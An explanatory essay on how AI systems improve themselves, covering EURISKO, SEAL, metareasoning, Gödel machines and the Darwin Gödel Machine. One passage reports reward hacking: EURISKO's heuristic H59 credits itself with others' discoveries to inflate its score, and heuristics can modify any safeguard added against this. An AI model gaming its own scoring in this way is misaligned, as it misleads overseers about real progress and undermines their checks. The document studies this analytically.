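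Lenat concedes that these were loopholes in the rules and taught little about naval design. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. The simulated battles gave the program reliable evidence about the game, and it learned to play well.

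The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. Many of EURISKO's best designs from 1981 were now illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics about the game still held. Using its heuristic about near-extremes, EURISKO soon designed a ship with practically no defence. It won again with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships, the opposite of its 1981 fleet. A program that had only stored a winning design would have had to start over, so the second win is better evidence of learned rules than the first.

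### How much of the work was Lenat's?

About every 12 hours of running time, Lenat read through the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and EURISKO 40%, and said neither could have won alone. A contributor to the LessWrong page *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* thinks 40% is probably too generous to EURISKO, because Lenat was promoting his software. The contributor sees EURISKO as a tool for simulations too tedious to do by hand.

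Neither figure is a measurement. The program probably contributed a good deal, since Lenat's own starting design resembled the human players' fleets and the final one didn't. But Lenat chose which heuristics survived, and those choices were part of the signal that EURISKO learned from. The wins therefore don't show that the program would have kept improving without him.

One heuristic, H59, quickly reached a Worth of nearly 999, close to the maximum, and Lenat at first couldn't see why. He found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This could happen without any intention to cheat, because EURISKO kept heuristics that scored well, and heuristics could edit the records that determined their scores. A fleet design couldn't edit the result of a battle in this way.

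Preventing this kind of trick was difficult because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually set aside a small amount of code that the rest of the program could not modify. Another faulty heuristic called for deleting every heuristic the machine had written. That heuristic was one of the first EURISKO deleted, which solved the problem.

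### Why new heuristics were hard to find

EURISKO did less well in mathematics. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, 11 of them useful heuristics. None was a powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown trace the difficulty to representation, the form in which a program stores what it knows. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp. Lisp is close enough to mathematics that a small change to the code often produced another sensible concept. For example, AM could turn its test for "a set whose members are all sets" into a test for a list of lists by replacing "set" with "list".

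Early versions of EURISKO made the same kinds of changes to heuristics whose conditions or actions were sometimes more than a page long. The results were almost always useless or worse. Lenat made progress by dividing each heuristic among dozens of specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to three. Changes to these small pieces produced good heuristics again. But the program needed new kinds of slots as it learned, about one for every seven heuristics.

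In 1983 Lenat was optimistic that EURISKO could keep up by inventing slots itself. Haase observes in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that the generation of automated mathematicians AM had seemed to promise never appeared.

AlphaZero avoids this difficulty because its training algorithm calculates which small change to each of the network's parameters would reduce the error, rather than relying on lucky edits. That calculation requires a smooth measure of error, which a page of Lisp doesn't have. AlphaZero's learning procedure is also a program without such a measure, and the training never changes it.

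### SEAL, a model that writes its own training data

Zweiger and colleagues' system, SEAL, lets a language model control part of its own training. Given a passage or a task, the model writes a "self-edit", which can contain training examples and settings such as the number of training rounds. Ordinary training on the self-edit then changes the model's parameters from θ to θ′:

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE),

where SE is the self-edit and SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on examples. SEAL also has an outer loop that teaches the model to write better self-edits, with the updated model's test score as the reward.

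In the main experiment, the model Qwen2.5-7B had to learn facts from Wikipedia passages and then answer questions without seeing the passages. For each passage, it wrote a list of implications, called a self-edit, and trained on it. To improve the self-edits, Zweiger and colleagues had the model write five for each of 50 passages, trained and tested the model separately on each one, and kept the best of each five. They then trained the model to write self-edits like those 50, and repeated the process once. As in expert iteration, the program tries many candidates, an outside test identifies the good ones, and the network learns to produce those directly.

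The final test had 974 questions about 200 new passages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model learned one passage at a time and when it learned all 200 together.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own implications, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
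| The passage and its own implications, after the outer loop | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone did almost nothing, so most of the gain came from how the model restated the material. Using the outer loop to improve the restating added 7.3 points for single passages and 2.8 for all 200 together. On single passages, SEAL beat the much larger GPT-4.1 by about seven questions out of 974, which is too few to show that SEAL's data was better. The outer loop taught the model, among other things, to write more detailed self-edits, and simply asking for longer ones also helped.

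This experiment involves both kinds of learning. The inner update stores facts, though in the model's parameters rather than in a notebook. The outer loop changes the model's rule for turning a text into study material, and that rule carried over to passages the model had never seen.

SEAL needs a test for every passage it learns from in the outer loop. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has access to the passage. That would let it learn from far more text, but it would also bring back the problem of a model marking its own work. Computing time is another obstacle. Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, and one round of 50 passages took about six hours on two high-end processors.

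### Forgetting, and skills kept as code

An agent that learns continually also has to keep what it learned before. Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a sequence of passages, updated it after each one and retested it on all the earlier ones. Its scores on the earlier passages gradually declined but didn't collapse completely.

Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A network uses the same parameters for many things, so a change that helps with a new passage can make it answer an old question wrongly. A notebook avoids this problem because adding a page doesn't change the others, though Ye and colleagues' 2026 experiments show that accumulated notes can do harm in other ways. SEAL's training didn't reward the model for remembering earlier passages, so the experiment provides a baseline but doesn't show how well a model rewarded for remembering could do.

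Engineers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into new training, or by penalising updates that move the model too far from its previous behaviour. But repeating old examples takes computing time, and a strong penalty also makes the model slower to learn new things. Liu and van der Schaar consider it an open question whether these methods can support improvement over a long period.

An agent can avoid some of the problem by writing its skills as programs. Liu and van der Schaar describe Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the building game Minecraft and stores each new skill as a function, a short, reusable piece of code. Later skills can call earlier ones, as a planner's routine for a mixed load might call its routine for glass. Adding a function changes the agent's rules without altering its other functions or the model's parameters, and the agent can test a function by running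 it. But the agent still has to pick the right function, and a skill written for one situation may fail in another.

### Should an agent choose what it learns?

In most of these systems, people decide what the agent practises and how it learns from practice. Liu and van der Schaar argue that relying on people for this can't sustain improvement across many kinds of tasks. A training procedure designed for one field may not work in another. Training on correct answers, for example, suits arithmetic but helps little with fine motor skills. A procedure can also stop working as the agent improves, just as an athlete who has mastered the basics needs a different coach. They conclude that an agent must be able to assess its own abilities, plan what and how to learn, and revise the plan as it progresses.

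The lorry planner benefits from choosing well what to practise. Suppose it has time to practise only one kind of load. Better handling of antiques would save an hour on each of ten loads a year, or ten hours. Better handling of groceries would save five minutes on each of 200 loads, or nearly 17 hours. If practice takes equally long for both, the planner should practise groceries. But it has to estimate these numbers, and a planner that remembers one very bad antiques job and forgets the routine loads will estimate them poorly. It would do better with a practice timetable drawn up by someone else.

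Voyager provides some evidence for the argument. It keeps track of its skills and sets its own next tasks, and it outperformed versions that followed outside guidance, including a curriculum designed by an expert. But Voyager chose only what to learn, while its method of learning stayed the same. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that few systems, if any, revise their method as they go, that their case studies are preliminary, and that the claim still needs systematic tests.

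AlphaZero shows that a fixed learning procedure need not soon stop improving an agent, at least within a single game with clear results. Liu and van der Schaar's argument is about agents that face changing tasks, so AlphaZero limits how widely it applies but doesn't refute it.

A second SEAL experiment tested whether a model can choose how to learn. A small model, Llama-3.2-1B, had to solve visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark after seeing a few examples of each. It chose how to make more examples from these, for instance by rotating them, and how to train on them. Without practice at making these choices, 20% of its self-edits led to a correct answer. After the outer loop had trained it on 11 puzzles, 72.5% did. A single configuration that people had designed for all the puzzles reached 100%. The comparison favours the human design because Zweiger and colleagues included only puzzles that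 a good configuration could solve, and the test had just eight puzzles. The experiment shows that a model can get much better at choosing how to learn, but its choices still fell short of a good fixed configuration.

SEAL's range of choices was also narrow, limited to training data and training settings. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit much more broadly, as any executable procedure a system uses to try to improve its future version. In principle, that could include collecting new data or changing the scaffold. But the study keeps SEAL's restriction because there are so many possible self-edits that they are hard to construct and evaluate.

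EURISKO had far more freedom four decades earlier. It could revise the heuristics it used to find other heuristics and invent new slots to store them in. It also produced H59, and Lenat read its results every morning. An agent that plans its own learning needs some measure of its progress. If it can alter that measure, it may learn to raise the score instead of improving its decisions.

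## When does more thinking pay?

An agent with good notes and good rules can often improve a decision further by thinking about it longer. The lorry planner can always examine one more arrangement, but the lorry stands idle in the meantime. More thinking is worthwhile when the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the delay.

### Choosing the best action and choosing well

In 1971 I. J. Good, who had earlier proved that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected payoff, distinguished two kinds of rationality. An agent with type I rationality takes the action with the highest expected payoff, given what it knows. An agent with type II rationality also takes into account the time and effort of working out what to do. Russell and Subramanian note in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that type I agents can't exist outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes computation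 and computation takes time.

The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the problem in 1967. Someone who bets on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply with standard decision theory, even if computing it cost more than the prize. The theory requires people to act on all the logical consequences of what they know, and the definition of π determines every digit.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, treats the consequences of what an agent already knows as uncertain until the agent works them out. In his example, one option pays $100. The other pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent has the number and needs no other facts, but it doesn't know which option pays more until it does the calculation. Calculating therefore works like making an observation, and its value is of the same kind as the value of information.

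That value depends on what the agent already believes. About one in 1,150 numbers of that length is prime, so if someone picked the number at random, the agent should take the second option, and testing first is worth only about nine cents. If a coin toss decided whether the number would be prime, the same test is worth $50.

### The value of a computation

Metareasoning is reasoning about which thinking to do and when to stop. Working out where the glass goes is ordinary reasoning about the load, while deciding whether to think about it for another ten minutes is metareasoning.

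Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, derived a formula for the value of one more step of search in a game, and they later extended the approach to computations in general. Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, explain the general version, which in slightly simplified notation is

V(S) = U(α_S) − U(α) − TC(|S|).

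Here S is a computation, α is the action the agent would take without it, and α_S is the action it would take afterwards. U measures how good an action's outcome is, ignoring delay. |S| is the time the computation takes, and TC is the loss from waiting that long. The agent performs the computation with the highest expected value, then compares the computations again, and acts once none has a positive expected value.

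Schut and Wooldridge describe a chief executive who will cut spending unless a week-long simulation favours closing factories. If it does, the simulation is worth the difference in value between closing factories in a week and cutting spending today. If it favours cutting spending, it has only delayed the cuts by a week.

The agent can't know α_S before it does the computation, so it has to work with expectations:

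E[V(S)] = E[maxᵢ uᵢ] − maxᵢ ûᵢ − TC(|S|),

where ûᵢ is its present estimate for action *i* and uᵢ is the estimate it will have after the computation.

Suppose an agent estimates option A at 10 and option B at 8. A computation would raise B's estimate to 14 with a probability of 0.3 and otherwise lower it to about 5.4. Weighted by probability, these results average 8, because an agent that expected the computation to raise its estimate should have raised it already. After the computation, the agent will take B at 14 in the first case and A at 10 in the second. Its expected value is therefore 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 10 = 11.2, a gain of 1.2 over taking A now. The agent should do the computation if it uses resources worth 0.5, but take A immediately if it uses resources worth 1.5.

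The agent can also use the formula to choose what to think about. Suppose another computation would raise A's estimate to 11 with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise lower it to 6. The expected value of the better option would then be 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 8 = 10.4, a gain of only 0.4, so the agent should examine B first if both computations use the same resources. A computation that could only change B's estimate to 7 or 9 would have no value, because the agent would choose A either way.

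Hay, Russell and colleagues argue in *Selecting Computations* (2012) that many search programs allocate their simulations badly because they use formulas designed for a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler loses money whenever he tries a bad machine, so the formulas steer him away from machines that look poor. But simulating a bad loading plan damages no crates and takes the same amount of computation as simulating a good one. The formulas also have no rule for when to stop. AlphaZero uses a formula of this kind and runs 800 simulations before a move, even if the first hundred make the best move clear.

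Russell and Wefald tested their approach on the board game Othello. Their program, which chose search steps in order of estimated value, played against alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. Both programs judged positions in the same way. Their program won convincingly and examined significantly fewer positions.

### Computations that help only together

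The Othello program valued each computation as if it were the last one before moving. Russell and Wefald showed that this assumption doesn't hold in general, because two computations can be useful together even when neither is useful alone.

In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues describe an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate one that the tornado badly damages costs 20. She initially gives each city a 10% chance of such damage. Not evacuating a city would cost 20 × 0.1 = 2 on average, so without more information she should evacuate it.

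Suppose she can run simulations for one city. If the first predicts no serious damage, the model that Callaway and colleagues use lowers the probability of damage to 5%. Doing nothing would then cost exactly 1, the same as evacuating, so the first simulation by itself is worth nothing. If a second simulation also predicts no serious damage, the probability falls to 3.3%, and doing nothing costs only 0.67. The chance that both simulations give this result is 85.5%, so the pair is worth 0.855 × 0.33, or about 0.29. If each simulation costs 0.1, the manager should run the first one, although a rule that looks only one step ahead would have her evacuate immediately.

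Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule favors more thinking, the best possible policy would also think more. An agent can therefore trust the rule when it favors continuing, but may stop too early by following it. If each computation helps less than the one before, the rule makes no mistakes.

They also propose a "blinkered" policy, which evaluates whole sequences of computations, but only about one option at a time. It would account for the value of the two tornado simulations. But the policy itself needs more computation, and Callaway and colleagues found that it scales much worse than the one-step rule.

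*Selecting Computations* also gives an upper limit on how much an agent should expect to think. If each computation lowers utility by the same amount, the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by that amount. Knowing the damage for certain would raise the emergency manager's expected utility by only 0.9, because she would still have to evacuate one time in ten. If each simulation lowers her utility by 0.1, she should expect to run at most nine.

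In a particular case, though, she may be right to run more simulations. If half of those she has run predict damage and half don't, she can be nearly as uncertain as when she began. She can't recover the resources she has already used, and another simulation may still be worth running. An agent that makes the best choice at every step can therefore use more resources on a decision than the decision was worth.

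### Deciding how long to decide

Comparing computations also takes thought. The manager needs time to work out which simulation to run, and she could also ask how long to spend working that out. Lipman describes the resulting regress: if an agent chooses actions imperfectly because choosing is costly, it should choose its decision procedures imperfectly for the same reason, and so on at every higher level. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) rejects metareasoning as an adequate model of bounded agents partly because of this regress, and adds that the higher-level problem is typically harder than the original.

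Lin, Kolobov and colleagues studied how much harder it is to schedule thinking and acting optimally than to plan, in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*. They considered an agent that must choose at each moment between improving its plan and following it, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. They proved that finding the best schedule takes at most polynomially longer than finding the plan, which is a modest increase by the standards of complexity theory. But their method may have to run the planner to the end first, in which case the schedule can't save any planning time. It also assumes that the agent knows in advance how its planner will progress. Lin and colleagues therefore call optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical" and use the one-step rule instead, repeating the estimate at every step. They report that this worked well in their experiments.

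Lipman answers the regress mathematically. He starts with the agent's possible actions, adds the procedures it could use to choose among them, then adds its ways of choosing among those procedures, such as buying a book of algorithms. He proved that continuing long enough, in general beyond any ordinary infinite sequence of steps, produces a set that contains every way the agent has of resolving its doubts about that set's options. The agent then takes whichever option looks best to it.

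This shows that a theory of limited rationality can be consistent, but it doesn't help an agent find a good option. Lipman says the sequence is for the theorist to work through, not the agent, and he allows the agent's view of its options to be completely wrong.

Russell and Subramanian propose judging whole programs instead of single decisions. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same hardware across the situations it will face. A designer can compare the programs beforehand, so the agent doesn't have to justify every calculation. The best program may do very little metareasoning. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* discusses a similar strategy in philosophy, that of judging an action by the quality of the deliberation behind it. On that view, a planner that stops after an hour and misses a better arrangement may still have acted rationally.

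In practice, the regress ends when an agent uses some rule without deliberating about it. The simplest kind of rule fixes the amount of thinking in advance, such as an hour for every load or six moves ahead in chess. It takes no time to apply, but it doesn't adjust for whether the load is difficult or the customer is waiting.

### Horvitz and Breese's stopping times

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, worked out how a cheap calculation can adjust the time spent on each problem. In one of their models, a solution improves quickly at first and then more slowly, so that its quality after *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−kt). Each second of delay costs *c*, and working out when to stop takes a short, constant time *m*. The net benefit is

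1 − e^(−kt) − c(t + m).

It is highest when another second improves the solution by exactly as much as the delay costs, which happens at

t* = ln(k/c) / k.

With *k* = 0.1, *c* = 0.04 and *m* = 0.01, the agent should think for 9.16 seconds, for a net benefit of 0.23. If the penalty for delay doubles to *c* = 0.08, it should think for only 2.23 seconds, and the net benefit falls to 0.02. An agent that still thought for 9.16 seconds would get about −0.13, which is worse than not thinking at all. Once *c* reaches *k*, the agent should act immediately.

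Horvitz and Breese also consider agents that can spend time finding a better way to solve a problem before starting. If the only aim is to finish as soon as possible, an agent should stop preparing when another minute of preparation would save just one minute of work. Suppose the lorry planner needs 100/(1 + *p*) minutes to plan a load after spending *p* minutes choosing a method. It should spend nine minutes on the method and ten on the plan, finishing in 19 minutes instead of 100.

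The regress doesn't arise in these calculations, because Horvitz and Breese solved the equations in advance and the agent only has to insert a few numbers. Those numbers have to be right, though. The planner could estimate *k* from old loads, but if today's is a new kind of load, the estimate may be badly wrong, and so may the stopping time.

### Learning which computations to perform

An agent can also learn from practice how much to think. Callaway and colleagues built a method that estimates the value of a computation from quantities that are easier to calculate. The gain from deciding right after the next computation usually underestimates this value because it ignores later computations. The gain from perfect information overestimates it because no real sequence of computations provides perfect information. The method takes a weighted average of these two gains and a third, the gain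 from perfect information about only the facts the computation bears on. It then subtracts a penalty for computing, weighted to allow for later computations.

The program practises on simulated problems to find good weights. It tries a set of weights, records the average reward minus a penalty for computation, and uses the results so far to pick the next set. With only a few weights to adjust, it usually finds a near-optimal policy in fewer than ten rounds.

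Callaway and colleagues compared the learned policy with other rules on two kinds of problem. In one, the agent could simulate up to five options before picking one. In the other, it had to plan a route through a branching tree, and could accept a penalty to reveal the reward at any point in the tree. The table gives the average reward after subtracting the penalty for thinking. For the route problem, this average is per step.

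| Rule for choosing computations | Picking one option | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered policy | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| One-step rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Think as long as allowed | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The best possible policy scored 0.660 at picking an option, so the learned policy reached 99.1% of the optimum. For routes, Callaway and colleagues could calculate the optimum only in the smallest trees, where the learned policy reached 98.4% of it. Thinking as long as possible did worst on both problems, though it would do well if computation carried almost no penalty. A general-purpose deep-learning method scored 0.58 at picking an option, even after more than five times as much practice. The learned policy did better because people had given it carefully chosen quantities to combine.

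These comparisons leave out the time the agent takes to choose a computation. Callaway and colleagues included that time in a test of the tornado problem, in which the manager had 24 hours and either 10 or 30 cities to consider. Choosing the next simulation took between one and three milliseconds, while running a simulation took at least a quarter of an hour. Even with a generous allowance for metareasoning, it took up at most the time of one simulation. The learned policy led to better evacuation decisions than spreading the simulations evenly, however long each simulation took.

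The test doesn't count the training the program did beforehand. If training uses resources worth *c* and improves each of *N* later decisions by *g*, its net value is *Ng − c*. An extra hour spent on Tuesday's load helps only on Tuesday, but learning to judge when a load is worth an extra hour helps on every later day. Learning when to think is therefore a clearer case of self-improvement than thinking longer.

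The problems in these tests were small and artificial, and the program had an exact model of what each computation could do. A lorry planner can seldom predict how much another ten minutes of computation will change its estimates. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) reports that most recent studies still rely on approximate solutions or small problems, and develops methods for larger ones.

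### Longer reasoning in language models

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Every token takes time and money, so the model or its user has to decide how much reasoning is worthwhile.

In ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the benefit of more reasoning varied with the harness. Moving from a lower reasoning setting to the highest raised the model's score by nearly eight points on the Standard harness, but made no difference on the harness that preserved earlier reasoning, where the model was already solving almost everything.

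The number of tokens is also a poor guide to how much useful thinking a model has done, because two models or two scaffolds can use very different amounts of reasoning to get the same result. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher and wrote far less when its scaffold preserved its earlier work, probably in part because it no longer had to repeat that work.

The returns from repeated attempts at a question can diminish. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 60% of the time. If it makes several independent attempts and gives the most common answer, it will be right 64.8% of the time with three attempts and 68.3% with five. The first two extra attempts add 4.8 points and the next two add 3.5. A second attempt alone adds nothing, because it can only confirm the first answer or produce a tie. An agent that judged each extra attempt only by its immediate gain would therefore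 stop after the first attempt, as the one-step rule does in the tornado example.

More attempts can also make the answer worse. If the model is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote over three attempts lowers its accuracy to 35.2%, and a vote over five lowers it to 31.7%, because its usual mistake becomes more likely to win. An ideal agent that knew this about itself would choose the less common answer and benefit from the extra attempts. If extra thinking is free, it therefore harms an agent only when the agent misjudges how reliable its own conclusions are. The same is true of free notes.

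In practice, a model's attempts are rarely independent, and the steps within one line of reasoning are even less so. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) cites a 2025 finding by Luo and colleagues that a model which begins with a poor approach seldom recovers, and performs nearly 20% worse as a result. Checking the later steps rarely helped. The value of computation spent on such checking is low because it hardly ever changes the answer. Starting again with a different approach may be worth more, even though it discards the work already done.

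### Matching effort to difficulty

Researchers have also trained models to adjust how long they reason. Oh and Gobet describe a method from 2024, by De Sabbata and colleagues, that uses the value of computation as a training reward. For a question *x* with the correct answer *y*, a piece of reasoning *z* earns

R = log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − γ l(z).

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The last term subtracts γ for each of the reasoning's l(z) tokens. If γ is 0.001 and the logarithm is natural, raising the probability from 50% to 90% offsets the penalty for about 588 tokens, but raising it from 90% to 99% offsets the penalty for only about 95. Models trained with this reward wrote shorter reasoning for easier questions and longer reasoning for harder ones.

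This reward differs from Russell and Wefald's value of computation because it is logarithmic. Raising the probability of the right answer from 0.1% to 1% increases the reward as much as raising it from 10% to 100%, even though in the first case the model still gets the question wrong 99 times in 100. The reward can therefore encourage a model to use many tokens on questions it will almost certainly get wrong.

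The calculation also requires knowing the correct answer, so a model can't do it for a new question. It must have learned to recognise, from the question or its progress so far, whether more reasoning is likely to help. The 2024 result shows that training can produce some of this skill, but not that a model would develop it without such a reward.

Oh and Gobet argue that most systems lack a separate step for this judgement and begin writing a solution immediately. Drawing on psychological theories of how people monitor their own thinking, they propose that a model should first assess a problem's difficulty and choose a strategy, then use the outcome to improve later assessments. They haven't tested the proposal. The assessment would also use tokens, so it would have to improve the model's approach often enough to justify them. If a model began badly on one question in ten, lost 20 percentage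 points of accuracy on those questions, and avoided half of the bad starts by assessing the questions first, its overall accuracy would rise by one point.

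## Can an agent redesign the way it thinks?

An agent redesigns the way it thinks when it changes the procedure it learns by. AlphaZero's training improved its moves but never changed that procedure. Suppose the lorry planner has always based its rules on whatever broke that month. If it starts loading similar crates in two different ways and comparing the breakages, it has changed how it learns, and all its later rules will come from the new method.

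Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, express the difference in two equations. Let π be the agent's way of doing its tasks, *r* its score, and *I* the algorithm that uses the score to improve π. Ordinary learning is then

πₜ₊₁ = I(πₜ, rₜ).

In a self-referential system, which can change the code that makes its changes, the algorithm also produces its own replacement:

(πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁) = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g),

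where *g* is the goal. A mistake in π spoils some decisions, but a mistake in *I* can spoil every later improvement, including any attempt to repair it. The agent therefore needs good grounds for accepting a change, and designers have tried both proof and testing.

### A machine that proves its changes are useful

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical machine that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

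The machine runs a single program, *p*, which starts with two parts. A solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. A proof searcher looks for useful changes to *p*. The machine's utility *u* is its expected total reward from now until the end of its lifetime.

The program also contains axioms, the starting statements for its proofs. They describe how each instruction changes the hardware, the resources each action uses, what is known about the environment, and what *p* itself contains. The machine can therefore reason about its own code as a mathematician reasons about an algorithm.

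The proof searcher writes a candidate program, called switchprog, that would rewrite *p*. It then tries to prove that, at some time *t* in the near future,

u(run switchprog at *t*) > u(keep *p* and go on searching).

If it finds a proof, it checks that *t* hasn't passed, waits until *t* and hands control to switchprog. Switchprog can rewrite any part of *p*, including the solver, the axioms and the proof searcher.

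The right-hand side makes the test hard to pass. Suppose a machine earns 1 an hour and has 100 hours left. One rewrite would take ten hours, during which the machine earns nothing, and would then double its hourly earnings. The machine would earn 90 × 2 = 180 in total, compared with 100 if it stayed unchanged. But if it searched for another five hours first, it might find an equally slow rewrite that triples its earnings, for a total of 5 + 85 × 3 = 260. If it didn't find one, it could still make the first rewrite and earn 5 + 85 × 2 = 175. With a 20% chance of finding the better rewrite, searching first would earn an average of 192, so the machine shouldn't make the first rewrite yet. With a 5% chance, the average would be about 179, slightly less than 180, so it should make the first rewrite now.

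Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows from this comparison. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has a higher expected utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find another. The machine can't settle for a small improvement that blocks a bigger one, because the expected utility of keeping *p* already includes the chance of finding the bigger one later. The proof must also account for how a rewrite affects all later rewrites. Schmidhuber therefore says that all the levels of deciding how to decide collapse into one, which would end the regress that Lipman described.

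### Why useful proofs are scarce

The theorem covers only the rewrites that the machine makes, and the machine may never make any. It also doesn't guarantee that the original solver is good. Axioms can be consistent with one another and still be false. If the planner's axioms wrongly described how glass breaks, for example, the planner could prove that a harmful loading method was useful.

Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof in any given consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic. Schmidhuber accepts that even a machine with unlimited computation would therefore have to ignore some good rewrites, because it couldn't prove that they were useful. He doesn't think this should worry anyone, since people couldn't prove it either.

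A more immediate limit for a real machine is that it must also ignore any rewrite whose value it can't prove with the time and memory it has. Schmidhuber's initial proof searcher tries small proof-writing programs and gives shorter ones more time. In a language with *K* instructions, a program of length *l* gets roughly K⁻ˡ of the search time. If there are ten instructions and a program 15 instructions long would find a useful proof in one second, the search could take about 10¹⁵ seconds, or 32 million years. The searcher is still optimal in the technical sense that this slowdown factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. The machine could replace the searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to prove that the change was worthwhile.

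The machine can easily prove that some changes are useful. If a change makes part of the proof searcher run twice as fast and takes almost no time to install, the machine can prove that the change is useful without calculating either side of the inequality exactly. Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites like this to be easier to justify than total ones.

It is much harder to prove that a different way of thinking will lead to better decisions. The planner could prove that a faster sorting routine gives the same results as its old one, but whether dividing the lorry into zones will break fewer crates depends on loads it hasn't seen. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives a similar example. A tool for running tests would seem to help an agent that writes software, but it may confuse the agent if its language model learned to work with a different setup. The paper concludes that,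 without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove in practice that such a change will help.

### Accepting a change because it passes a test

Schmidhuber had already built learners that relied on experience instead of proof. At certain checkpoints, his success-story algorithm undid any self-modification that hadn't been followed by a higher reward rate. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, partly because an agent with only one life can't live out one plan and then go back to try another.

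Testing is easier when the agent can repeat its tasks. The planner, for example, can simulate a new method on fifty old loads. But the results cover only a sample of tasks. If an agent solves half of 60 test problems, its score has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so a new version that scores four points higher may be no better. Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions also tends to favour lucky ones.

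According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), building a fully self-referential solver was not feasible until powerful language-model agents arrived. Yin and colleagues' Gödel Agent was an early attempt. It can read its own code in the computer's memory and replace parts of it while running, including the function that decides what to change next. It can also measure its performance on a task and call its improvement function again.

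In the main comparison, GPT-4o made the changes and the older GPT-3.5 did the tasks. Gödel Agent matched or beat Meta Agent Search on four benchmarks. In Meta Agent Search, a fixed program designs the agents. Yin and colleagues report an 11% advantage in mathematics, but only a slight one on questions that mainly required knowledge.

Despite its name, Gödel Agent proves nothing about its changes, and its basic algorithm doesn't require a new version to score higher before replacing the old one. The language model decides when to run a test and what to do about the result, so a bad edit can damage the only copy of the agent.

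### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this danger by keeping an archive of earlier versions. It begins with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. In the main experiment, the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had a tool for running commands and a file editor that could only display or overwrite a whole file.

Each cycle starts with the choice of a parent from the archive. If an agent has solved a fraction α of its test problems and has *n* working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

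w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that scores 50% and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. Once it has four children, its weight drops to 0.1. An agent that scores 20% and has no children gets a weight of 0.047, so the program will still sometimes build on a weak agent.

Next, OpenAI's model o1 reads the parent's code and the record of a problem the parent failed to solve. It proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer. The parent then carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.

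The child first attempts ten benchmark problems. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents attempt 200 in total. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. A change that lowers the score at first may make a later improvement possible. The line of agents leading to the eventual winner included two such drops.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems in real Python software, and the agent must change the code to pass hidden tests. Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages. The scores are percentages of problems solved, and the Polyglot scores come from a 50-problem sample.

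| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new agents could view selected lines of a file and replace short passages. They also made several attempts at a problem and used another model to pick the best one.

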